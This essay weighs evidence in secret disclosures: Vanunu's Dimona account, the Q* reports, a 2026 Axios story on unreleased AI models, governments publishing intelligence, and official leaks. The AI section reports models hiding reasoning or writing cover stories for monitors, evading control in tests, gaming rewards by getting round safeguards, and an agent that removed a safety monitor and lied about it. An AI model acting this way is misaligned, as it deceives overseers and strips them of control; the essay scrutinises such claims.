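Vanunu had to wait in London while the paper checked his account. Hounam writes that Vanunu became irritated with the people looking after him and upset that the paper was delaying the story for more checks. He began to take walks alone, and in Leicester Square he met a woman who called herself Cindy and claimed to be an American tourist. She worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. On 30 September 1986 they flew to Rome, where agents overpowered him, drugged him and took him to Israel by boat.

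Taylor examined the evidence only in the week before The Sunday Times published on 5 October. Israel held Vanunu in solitary confinement for nearly 12 of his 18 years in prison, and his cell had no daylight for the first 30 months.

The kidnapping can't simply be blamed on the checks, because Hounam later learned that Mossad was already following Vanunu and might have caught him whenever the story appeared. The paper also had good reasons to wait, since after the Hitler diaries few people would have believed an unchecked story of this size. The paper is better criticised for how it protected Vanunu. A newspaper that needs weeks to verify a dangerous story has to keep its source safe during that time, and Vanunu was increasingly unhappy and walking around London by himself.

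Publication may have helped Vanunu once he was in Israel. Hounam suspects that, if there had been no international publicity, the authorities would have tried and jailed him without anyone outside his family knowing. They still tried him behind closed doors, but they had to admit that they were holding him.

### How many weapons?

The Sunday Times reported that Dimona produced 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs, and its experts calculated that Israel had assembled between 100 and 200 weapons. Earlier estimates were far lower. According to MERIP, the CIA reportedly put the number at 10 to 20 in 1981, and the proliferation expert Leonard Spector put it at 20 to 25 in 1985, with one or two more in the past year.

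In 2021 Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin reconstructed Dimona's output with a computer model of the reactor. They used design details that American inspectors had recorded in 1961, along with transcripts of Vanunu's interviews. They concluded that Dimona made about 20 kilograms a year in Vanunu's time, half the published figure.

Both figures come from things Vanunu told his interviewers. He described a liquid containing 0.175 grams of plutonium per litre, flowing at 20.9 litres an hour, in a plant that ran day and night for about 242 days a year:

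0.175 × 20.9 × 24 × 242 ≈ 21,200 grams, or about 21 kilograms a year

He also said that the plant made nine plutonium "buttons" a week, each weighing 130 grams. Over the same 242 days, or 34.6 weeks, this gives a much higher total:

9 × 130 × 34.6 ≈ 40,500 grams, or about 40 kilograms a year

The two researchers think the higher total is most likely wrong, because it would have required more uranium and power than the reactor's design could plausibly allow. They suggest that some buttons contained plutonium from older weapons, which Israel was recycling into new designs without Vanunu's knowledge. If so, he counted the buttons correctly, but not all the plutonium in them was new, as had been assumed.

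The flow rates alone are inconclusive. Vanunu also mentioned flows of up to 35 litres an hour, which would yield nearly 36 kilograms if the plant sustained them all season. Barnaby may have had these faster flows in mind when he told the paper that the flow rates confirmed the quantities of plutonium.

A stronger argument for the lower figure is that it fits the size of the reactor described in 1961, which held about 8.5 tonnes of uranium in rods 3.56 centimetres thick. Vanunu's numbers imply 0.39 grams of plutonium per kilogram of used uranium fuel, so extracting 20 kilograms of plutonium a year would have required about 51 tonnes of uranium, or three loads of 17 tonnes. But Vanunu said the rods were two inches (about 5 centimetres) thick, which would almost exactly double the reactor's load, to about 17 tonnes.

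The reconstruction puts total plutonium production up to 1986 at 390 kilograms. That is enough for about 97 weapons at 4 kilograms each, the amount the Sunday Times's figures imply, or 78 at 5 kilograms each, the amount the two researchers assume. The bottom of the newspaper's range was therefore about the most the plutonium could have supplied, and the top was far too high. But the older estimates were much too low if Israel turned most of its plutonium into weapons.

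Plutonium totals are an uncertain guide to the number of weapons. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin estimate that Dimona had produced 830 kilograms by the end of 2020, give or take 100, enough for 150 to 190 warheads. They cite independent estimates that Israel actually has 80 to 85.

The reconstruction also relies on assumptions. It puts the reactor's power in Vanunu's time at 86 megawatts, well below the 150 the newspaper thought probable, but nobody outside the programme knows the true figure. Satellite images show no new cooling towers since 1971, so the researchers had to assume that Israel upgraded the cooling system in ways the images wouldn't show. Because the model uses Vanunu's numbers, it is a better test of whether his account is consistent and physically possible than of whether it is true.

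Vanunu's direct observations have held up best. There is now broad agreement that his information about Dimona between 1977 and 1985 was genuine. He described the production of tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes bombs more powerful, and the model shows that the reactor could have made 50 to 60 grams of it a year. An arsenal of about 100 advanced warheads would need roughly that much each year to replace the tritium that decays.

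Vanunu's account was weaker where he described things he hadn't seen. He said that Israel was enriching uranium at Dimona with lasers and centrifuges, but he had no access to those areas. Israel publicly acknowledged laser research there, which makes the claim believable, but no public evidence shows that a production plant existed.

### The reports about "Q*"

The reporters who covered OpenAI in November 2023 had no evidence comparable to Vanunu's photographs. OpenAI's board had just dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that before the dismissal several researchers had warned the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The report linked the warning to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve some mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. Some people at OpenAI thought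 it might be a breakthrough towards AI that could outperform humans at most kinds of valuable work.

Reuters said it had not seen the researchers' letter and could not verify the model's abilities. The Verge, a technology news site, then cited another unnamed person who said the board had never received such a letter. Altman later referred to an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that something called Q* existed but doesn't show that it was dangerous.

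Later releases supported the modest technical claim. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry. That September OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and was much better at mathematics than its predecessors. There was less support for the alarming claims. Nothing in the release of o1 showed a threat to humanity, and according to OpenAI's summary of an outside law firm's review, the board had not dismissed Altman over product safety or the pace of development.

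### Axios on unreleased models

Three years later, on 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published much broader claims. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had become "difficult, if not impossible" to contain or control in internal tests.

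The sources had reasons to stay anonymous. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats had written to Altman the previous month about fired safety researchers and asked him to protect whistleblowers. But anonymity keeps readers from judging what each person could have known. Mills describes the sources as familiar with the companies' internal debates, and some worked elsewhere. Having two dozen sources is good evidence that the debate was widespread, but it doesn't show that they all watched a model evade control or that they learned of it separately.

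The statements in the article are also of very different kinds.

| What the sources said | Kind of statement | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more capable than public ones | Observation, without figures | Outsiders in part, from published results |
| Models were difficult or impossible to control in tests | Observation mixed with interpretation | People with the test records |
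| Some models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it | Observation | People with the test records |
| They did this to satisfy human monitors | Interpretation | Researchers who can run further tests on the models |
| Training methods are widening the gap between capability and control | Interpretation | Outside researchers in part, using other models |
| Staff disagree about whether to release or train new models | Observation | Other employees |
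| Models smarter than people will successfully trick them | Opinion about the future | Nobody yet |
| Executives will put profit before safety | Opinion about the future | Outsiders in part, from what the companies do |

The claim about control is the most important and the hardest to assess. Mills does not name the models or the tests, or say how often control failed. "Difficult" and "impossible" would also be very different results, because engineers can still run a model that needs constant supervision but would have no safe way to use one that defeats every safeguard.

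The claim about hidden reasoning needs similar care. Developers have monitored models partly by having them write out their reasoning before they act, so that a person or another program can look for signs of rule-breaking. Mills's sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people checking it. Test records could show that a model's written reasoning didn't match its actions. Showing that the model intended to deceive is harder, because training can also produce inaccurate explanations as a side effect. Researchers could test for intent by changing the cues that suggest someone is watching and seeing whether the mismatch changes too.

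Mills explains the danger partly through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. A capable model may find ways to get the reward without doing the task properly, including by getting round safeguards. This is a plausible cause of the behaviour, but readers can't judge from it how serious the behaviour was in the unreleased models.

### What outsiders could confirm

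Outsiders can check some of the evidence about capability. Mills points to an Anthropic mathematician who presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, after using an unreleased version of Claude. Other mathematicians can examine the proof. If it is correct, it will show that the model can help with very difficult mathematics, but it won't show whether Anthropic can control the model.

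Mills also attributes the July attack on Hugging Face to unreleased models. That is only partly right, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a sceptical account of the Axios report. OpenAI had said the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and a more capable unreleased one. The attack is still good evidence that OpenAI failed to contain its models at least once.

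Neither company's reply directly addressed the central claim, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that no executive responded to the specific charge about profits. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and mentioned that it had delayed the pretraining (the initial training stage) of a recent model to allow for more security.

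OpenAI had already supported part of the account on the record. Two days before the Axios report, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that its models had developed "transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he also expected today's ways of auditing models to become even less reliable, and models to get better at recognising a test. In October the company had disclosed that an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). These statements make the sources' account more believable, but they don't establish what happened in the tests Axios described.

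Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave more detail about the delay on 30 November, in an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Amodei wrote that the delay wasn't caused by a safety or security incident, or by a credible concern about one. This doesn't refute the Axios report, because he was explaining only one decision and may not count a worrying result in a controlled test as an incident.

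He disagreed with the insiders who want to stop training. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, he says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, points out that the company had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The post complains that nobody outside can verify the dates, but accepts that a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. The post also mentions that Anthropic was holding back the general release of some newer models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. This partly confirms that Anthropic had trouble making models safe enough to release, but the stated reason was misuse by people, whereas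 Axios's sources were worried about what the models might do on their own.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes their warning that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". They were writing about future superintelligence, and Mills reports that the companies' internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies' leaders cited their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short on safety. Those decisions suggest that some models weren't ready for the public, but a company can hold a model back for many reasons less serious than losing control of it.

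Some sceptics think warnings like these serve the companies' interests, because strict rules could keep out competitors. Anthropic's shares had begun trading five days before the Axios report, and a claim that its models are astonishingly powerful might appeal to investors. But the sources accused their own executives of being out of touch with the risks, which would be an odd message for a company to spread about itself. The motive matters less if outsiders can examine the evidence.

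A few outsiders have had some of the necessary access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate supports the sources' description of rapid progress but doesn't test the claim about control. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the evaluators have not received everything that promise implied.

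Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 4 December 2026) that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Her institute supports compulsory audits, and she was speaking generally, not reporting a test of these models. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has called for the public to hear directly from the employees. At a hearing, legislators could ask them which model they meant, what it did, and whether they saw it themselves.

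## When a government reveals what another state is hiding

The United States had concluded by 1969 that Israel had a nuclear weapon, 17 years before The Sunday Times published Mordechai Vanunu's account. American leaders kept that conclusion secret and encouraged Israel to stay quiet too. An intelligence agency can find a hidden programme long before any insider speaks publicly, but the public may hear nothing unless its government decides to publish the finding.

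A government that discovers another state's secret programme has four main options. It can stay silent, perhaps while pressing the other state in private. It can tell its allies, who may join in sanctions or stop selling equipment. It can give its evidence to an international inspectorate such as the IAEA, which may be able to visit the site. Finally, it can make its findings public.

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson give two reasons why a government might not publish what it knows about another state's weapons programme, even when it wants the programme stopped. Publication exposes intelligence sources, and publicity can weaken the rule that the other state has broken.

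### What publication costs an intelligence agency

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal a violation but hold back because the evidence would show how they obtained it. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, they describe this as a conflict between an incrimination benefit and an adaptation cost. The incrimination benefit is what a government gains by proving that another state broke the rules, such as support for sanctions. The adaptation cost is the harm it suffers when others change their behaviour in response. A state that sees satellite photographs of its secret plant may build the next one underground, and one that reads transcripts of its phone calls will find another way to talk. If the evidence exposes a human source, that person may go to prison or die.

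Publication can also prompt those responsible to destroy the evidence. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had the chance to destroy the graves and scatter what was in them.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy published photographs from U-2 spy planes that proved the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. The photographs won him a great deal of support, but Carnegie and Carson quote a CIA memo from March 1963 warning that the Soviets would now know exactly which mistakes to avoid. Publication does less harm to future intelligence gathering when the target lacks the money or skill to adapt, or when a leak is about to expose the collection method anyway.

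A government can leave out the details that point to its source. American agencies share warnings about terrorism using tearlines, the parts of a report that they have cleared for release (National Intelligence University, 2024). This works well between agencies that trust each other, but a public accusation needs more proof because readers know that the accuser has an agenda.

In June 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said, without publishing evidence, that Russia had carried out nuclear tests with an explosive yield. Russia dismissed the claim as groundless. That same week the US military released a video that appeared to show an Iranian crew removing an unexploded mine from an oil tanker. Carnegie and Carson's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, published by Good Authority, says that even some American allies questioned the video. A government can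 therefore expose some of its methods and still fail to persuade viewers if they can't tell what the images show.

### Sharing intelligence with inspectors

Carnegie and Carson's solution is for a state to give its evidence to an international body that can keep secrets. The body checks the evidence and publishes its conclusions without the sensitive details. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked this way. The United States was reluctant to give it intelligence until the tribunal created procedures to protect confidential material. American intelligence then helped prosecutors indict several leaders, including Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia.

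Nuclear inspectors and intelligence agencies need each other. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, points out that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret site, while inspectors can visit it and have more legitimacy when they report what they found. The IAEA has become more open about relying on outside information. According to an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the IAEA began to speak of "information-driven safeguards", meaning it would search many kinds of data for activities that states had not reported. Many of its member states knew little about the change as it happened.

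For a 2019 paper, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on the intelligence that states had given the IAEA and combined it with an analysis of every nuclear proliferation case. They found that better protection of intelligence at the agency led states to share more of it, as their theory predicts. They also found that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. This fall is harder to interpret, because the IAEA also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, and because a state that hides its plants better will have fewer suspected ones.

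Confidentiality gives the states with the best intelligence quiet influence, because they decide which violations inspectors hear about. Israel's dealings with the IAEA over Iran are an example. According to *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), a report from the American advocacy institute FDD, Israeli agents took half a ton of files on nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Iran in January 2018, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu revealed the raid that April. Acton (2018) noted in *Making Sense of Netanyahu's Strange Slideshow* that Netanyahu had presumably shown only a small fraction of what he had.

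The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* says that several published IAEA reports on Iran's weapons research drew partly on intelligence from Israel and other countries. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a weapon within a year, or even within months. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *The Intelligence Behind the Strike* says this conflicted with the view of American intelligence agencies and most nuclear experts. Israel's forecast could be wrong even if its files are genuine. Inspectors who depend on one government for leads are also likely to hear more about its enemies than about its friends.

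### How publicity can weaken a rule

Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), accept the common view that exposing violations often strengthens a rule, because the violator suffers and everyone else sees that cheating backfires. They also describe two ways in which exposure can fail to strengthen the rule.

Publicising violations can encourage more of them through what some scholars call the pessimism mechanism. States obey a rule partly because they believe that nearly everyone else does, so a state that learns of many violations may decide that breaking the rule would do little harm to its reputation. Researchers have found something similar in tax compliance, where people who can't see others cheating underestimate how common it is. Publicity has less of this effect if everyone already assumes that cheating is widespread.

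The other is the threat mechanism, in which a particular violation frightens a neighbour. A country that learns its enemy is building a bomb may start building one too, even if every other state is obeying the treaty.

Carnegie and Carson turn this into a game between an enforcer, E, which wants states to obey the rule, and two other states, A and B. It has six steps:

1. Chance determines whether A would gain a lot or a little from breaking the rule. B knows only the odds.
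2. A breaks the rule or obeys it. E can see which, but B can't.
3. If A has broken the rule, chance determines whether E can punish it heavily or only lightly.
4. E publishes the violation or hides it. E can't invent a violation.
5. If E publishes, A either gives up its programme and escapes punishment, or continues and is punished.
6. B decides whether to obey the rule, knowing only what E has published.

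B's decision depends on three amounts. Let b be what B would gain from having its own weapons, d the extra security it would get from matching A's weapons, and Ω the value it places on each state that obeys the rule. The interesting case is

b < Ω < b + d

Here B would lose by arming if A is unarmed, because b is less than Ω, but would gain if A is armed, because b + d is more than Ω. B therefore does whatever it believes A is doing.

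E gains Θ for each state that obeys and loses a small amount, s, if it hides a violation. If E publishes and A gives up, both states obey and E gets 2Θ. If E publishes and A continues, B arms as well and E gets nothing. If E hides the violation and B remains unarmed, E gets Θ − s. So E does best to hide a violation when A won't give up and B would arm only if it knew. Otherwise E should publish. Publication does no damage if B would obey anyway, and hiding the violation achieves nothing if B would arm anyway.

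Carnegie and Carson prove in an appendix that E gains from staying silent only if B is unsure how much A wanted weapons or how severely E could punish A. If B knew both, it could work out whether A had cheated. The proofs also assume that B values each obedient state equally, however many others obey. This assumption rules out the pessimism mechanism, so the proofs support only the argument about threats, and the evidence for pessimism has to come from history.

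In the game, E knows whether A will give up. A real government has to guess, and a simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the guess. Suppose that publication reverses the violation with probability r, which is worth 10 to the enforcer, and otherwise provokes a second violator, which costs it 8. If silence is worth nothing, publication pays when

10r − 8(1 − r) > 0, or r > 8/18 ≈ 0.44

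If the government would also lose an intelligence source worth 3 by publishing, publishing is better than silence only if r exceeds about 0.61. A government has more reason to publish if it expects the secret to come out anyway. Leaving the lost source aside, if there is an even chance that the second state will discover the programme and arm in any case, silence has an expected loss of 4, and publishing is better once r exceeds about 0.22.

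### Thirteen nuclear programmes

Carnegie and Carson used declassified American documents to test their theory on 13 secret nuclear programmes that were active after 1967. They recorded whether US officials expected the violator to back down, whether officials expected other states to follow its example, and what the United States did with its information.

| | Violator likely to give way | Violator unlikely to give way |
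|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Argentina, Brazil |
| High risk that others would follow | Publicised: Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | Hidden: India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

All 13 fit the theory. Israel is the clearest example of concealment. American threats and security guarantees had failed, and Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, believed that no Israeli prime minister could give up the weapons. Officials feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or eventually build their own bombs, and that countries further away would be less likely to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a July 1969 memo Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached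 an understanding that September to keep the arsenal secret. The New York Times reported on the arsenal in 1970, but Carnegie and Carson found no sign that the administration had authorised the leak.

South Korea was different because the United States had enough influence to stop it. In 1975 American officials learned that the country was moving towards a bomb. They threatened to cut $225 million in annual military aid, among other measures, and South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976. The United States publicised Brazil's programme even though it expected pressure to fail, because Argentina, the only country that seemed at all likely to respond, was already holding nuclear talks with Brazil. The pressure angered both countries and pushed them to cooperate with each other.

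The documents are good evidence of motive, because officials wrote them for each other and did not expect the public to read them. The labels in the table are less precise. Carnegie and Carson count a programme as publicised if the United States told other governments privately, so the South Korean case, in which it quietly warned suppliers and authorised leaks to the press, has the same label as an open accusation. They count a programme as hidden if the United States concealed it at any stage. That category includes South Africa, although American officials said publicly in 1977 that they had stopped a South African nuclear test, and Pakistan, although the United States gave France intelligence about Pakistan's programme before it began to hide it. Carnegie and Carson's test shows when officials wanted to limit what others knew, but is weaker evidence of how they chose between telling allies,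 telling inspectors and publishing.

Carnegie and Carson argue that the United States was not simply protecting its friends, because it hid the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies, and exposed that of South Korea, which was. They accept that Pakistan is a weaker case for their theory. Publicity would have forced a cut in American aid, and the Reagan administration kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device long after it knew otherwise.

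### The damage to trust

If an enforcer sometimes hides violations, other states can no longer treat its silence as a sign of compliance. In the game, this could cause the spread of weapons that concealment was meant to prevent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B gains 1 by obeying the rule if A is unarmed but loses 4 by obeying if A is secretly armed. E can force half of all determined violators to give up, and hides the rest. B should then obey only if it thinks the chance that A never wanted weapons much is at least two-thirds. Below that, B will arm even if A has done nothing wrong. If E always published what it found, B could safely obey whenever it heard nothing.

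The enforcer can't solve this with a promise, because other states know it will have a strong reason to break its word once it finds a violation it can't reverse.

American intelligence saw signs in 1985 that Iraq had revived its weapons programme and gave clearer warnings by 1988, but officials neither raised it with Iraq nor mentioned it publicly. International inspectors uncovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Carnegie and Carson suggest, as a plausible interpretation, that worry about this kind of concealment partly explains why states then gave the IAEA stronger powers.

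Concealment is also unfair to a country whose neighbour is secretly building a bomb. The country's ignorance may be good for the treaty, but it might prefer to know and decide how to defend itself. An inspectorate that publishes its conclusions reduces this problem but can't remove it, because a government that wants to hide another state's violation can withhold the evidence from the inspectors too.

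### The Syrian reactor

Carnegie and Carson left Syria out of their test because the United States didn't know more than other states about its programme. Israel had found the programme first. In the spring of 2007 it showed American officials photographs of a building in eastern Syria, which Israeli aircraft destroyed on 6 September. American officials made this public on 24 April 2008, about a year after seeing the photographs.

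In 2008, US intelligence officials told Congress and reporters that a building Israel had bombed in Syria the year before was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, which Syria had built with North Korean help. As evidence they showed photographs from inside and outside the building and compared its design with a North Korean reactor. They did not say how the photographs had been obtained. They said they had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium.

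Fear that neighbours would arm themselves can't explain the delay, because they had little reason to do so once the reactor no longer existed. American officials said they had feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate against Israel and start a war. *First an Inch, then a Mile*, an article from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists escalation, ridicule, politicisation and danger to sources among the risks of publishing intelligence.

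The delay made the inspectors' work harder. By the time they reached the site in June 2008, Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. They found particles of processed uranium but took until May 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. The IAEA's board then voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and Syria continued to deny that it had built a reactor. If Israel or the United States had told the inspectors about the building before the bombing, they might have been able to examine it, though Syria could have refused to let them in.

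### Fordow

Carnegie and Carson excluded Iran because its case was still open. On 25 September 2009, President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which American officials said they had known about for several years. Four days earlier, Iran had written to the IAEA to say that it was building a new plant. American officials believed it did so because it had discovered that the plant was no longer secret.

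The three governments gave the IAEA detailed evidence the day before they spoke. In public they described the plant's location and approximate size, but offered little proof and did not say how they had found it. They needed little proof because Iran had already admitted that the plant existed. The admission also meant that speaking out put their sources at less risk, since Iran knew by then that it was being watched.

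In November, after the inspectors' visit, the IAEA's board voted 25 to 3 to urge Iran to stop building the plant, and this time Russia and China voted in favour. Giving inspectors the evidence first, and having a site they could visit, probably made it easier to win over governments that distrusted American intelligence. Iran still began enriching uranium at Fordow about two years later. A government that judges publication only by whether it reverses a violation would therefore count Fordow as a failure, even though publication ended the secrecy.

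### Russia's plan to invade Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States published far more intelligence than it had about Syria or Iran, and much faster. American officials concluded in the autumn of 2021 that Russia was preparing a large attack, and they warned allies privately. In early December the Washington Post reported the plan, based on an unclassified intelligence document with satellite photographs. This was about two months after officials had reached their conclusion and 12 weeks before the invasion.

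Over the next weeks officials also described specific plots. In early February they said that Russia was planning to film a staged Ukrainian attack, with actors and corpses, as a pretext for war. They published no footage or documents from the plot. When a reporter asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman replied that the declassified statement was the evidence. The claims about troop movements were easier to believe because commercial satellite companies were publishing their own photographs.

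Britain and several eastern European governments took the warnings seriously. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly complained about panic, and officials in France and Germany doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion. Mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had made many people wary of American intelligence. The sceptics mostly accepted that the troops were there but disagreed about what Russia intended to do with them, which could not be determined from photographs.

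The argument about threats reverses when the hidden thing is a planned invasion. An enforcer exposing a nuclear programme doesn't want frightened neighbours to arm, but a government exposing an invasion plan wants the victim and its allies to prepare. The loss of 8 in the simplified sum above therefore becomes a gain, and publication can be worthwhile even if there is almost no chance of stopping the attack.

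Officials also hoped to discredit Russia's pretexts before it could use them, a tactic called "prebunking". National Intelligence University reports that policymakers see prebunking as a possible model for dealing with other adversaries, including China. The success of prebunking is hard to measure. The invasion proved that the main warning was right, but the staged video that US officials had warned of never appeared. Russia may have dropped the plan because the United States exposed it, or the intelligence may have been wrong, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

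## Leaks by officials: authorised, tolerated and unauthorised

The United States put its name to most of its warnings about Ukraine, but officials also give secrets to reporters on condition of anonymity. Readers then can't tell whether the president approved the disclosure, a department head tolerated it, or an employee broke the law. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) tries to explain why American governments condemn such disclosures so loudly but punish so few of them. He interviewed about two dozen current and former officials, almost all of whom wanted anonymity, and requested records from a dozen agencies.

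Most leaks seem to come from senior officials. In a survey from the mid-1980s, 42 percent of current and former senior officials said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press, and the survey's designers thought the true share was higher. Junior staff seldom meet reporters, know fewer newsworthy secrets, and risk more by leaking.

### Plants, pleaks and leaks

A plant looks like a leak, but the president or his close aides authorised it. A leak in the strict sense has no approval at all. Pozen thinks most anonymous disclosures fall between the two, and calls them "pleaks".

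| Kind | Who approved it | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The president or his close aides | An aide gives a reporter a secret on the president's instructions |
| Pleak | Nobody clearly did, but superiors tolerate it | A senior official with permission to discuss a subject reveals more than anyone cleared |
| Leak | Nobody | An employee copies secret files and sends them to a journalist |

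Pozen places a disclosure on this scale by considering how close the speaker is to the president, how much the president would want the fact to come out, and whether he would plausibly have let that official release it that way. A secretary of state who briefs a reporter may annoy the White House, but she can declassify her own department's secrets and has a good claim to speak on foreign policy. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, once said that "someone at my level never leaks". Pozen takes this to mean that Brzezinski's disclosures were in effect the president's own.

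One article can mix all three kinds. A reporter may get a fragment from an unauthorised source, add public information, and then tell the White House that the story will run regardless. Officials then start talking to the reporter to limit the damage. Pozen suggests that something like this happened with a 2012 New York Times report on the American role in Stuxnet, a computer virus that attacked Iran's enrichment plants.

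### Why a government might want some leaks

In 2012 unnamed American officials told newspapers about the CIA's secret drone strikes in Yemen, and several reports added that Yemen's government had consented. Pozen assumes, for the sake of argument, that the White House arranged these leaks. The stories built support at home and suggested that the strikes respected Yemen's sovereignty. Because nobody had officially acknowledged the programme, Yemen's leaders avoided some embarrassment and the CIA could still refuse to confirm or deny that it held any records. Officials also use such leaks to test a policy they may later disown, or to warn an adversary without opening talks.

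This works only while readers are unsure who is talking. If the government caught everyone who leaked without permission, readers would conclude that any unpunished disclosure came from the White House. A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that half of all anonymous disclosures are plants and half are unauthorised, and that the government visibly pursues one in ten of the unauthorised ones and none of the plants. When a reader sees no pursuit, the chance that the disclosure was a plant is

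0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53 percent

which is hardly more than before. If the government pursued nine in ten, the chance would be

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91 percent

The real figure would be higher, since the threat of prosecution would deter many leakers. Pozen summarises his argument as "plants need to be watered with leaks". Reporters benefit too, he says, because they would look like mouthpieces if all their anonymous sources worked for the president. He also thinks leaks help presidents keep the public's trust, since people who expect abuses to come out worry less about official secrecy. This last claim is the least certain, because some leaks reveal abuses and so damage trust directly.

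### A dozen prosecutions in 96 years

The Espionage Act of 1917 and other laws make almost any deliberate leak of classified information a crime. Yet Pozen counted only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the press in the 96 years after the act. The usual list had 11, eight of them under President Obama. The total could be as much as double, depending on whether it includes cases such as a colonel's court martial in 1957 or the failed prosecution of two lobbyists in 2005–2006. According to the national security law website Just Security, Samuel Morison's conviction in 1985 was the first under the act for giving secrets to the press instead of a foreign government.

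Officials usually explain the low number of prosecutions by saying that leakers are hard to find and that trials would expose more secrets. Pozen accepts that both problems are real but doubts they are the main cause. From 2005 to 2009, agencies reported about 37 leaks a year to the Justice Department. The FBI investigated only 26 in all, but it identified suspects in 14 of them. The department's own rules allowed prosecutors to subpoena journalists only as a last resort. A 1980 law lets courts handle classified evidence without publishing it. In the first leak trial where the government used that law, the jury convicted Morison on every count.

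Many agencies made little effort to punish leakers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Energy, State and the Treasury found no records of punishing anyone for leaking to the press, although reprimanding an employee requires no jury and attracts little publicity. Their searches may have missed some cases, and other agencies, including the FBI, had not yet answered Pozen's requests. When President Reagan tried to introduce lie-detector tests and limits on contact with reporters, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that nobody in his department would take a test, and the plan collapsed within three weeks.

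Senior officials also have reason to fear a thorough investigation. In the 2000s a special prosecutor with unusually wide powers investigated who had revealed a CIA officer's identity. The vice-president's chief of staff was convicted of perjury and obstruction of justice in the case.

### The count since 2013

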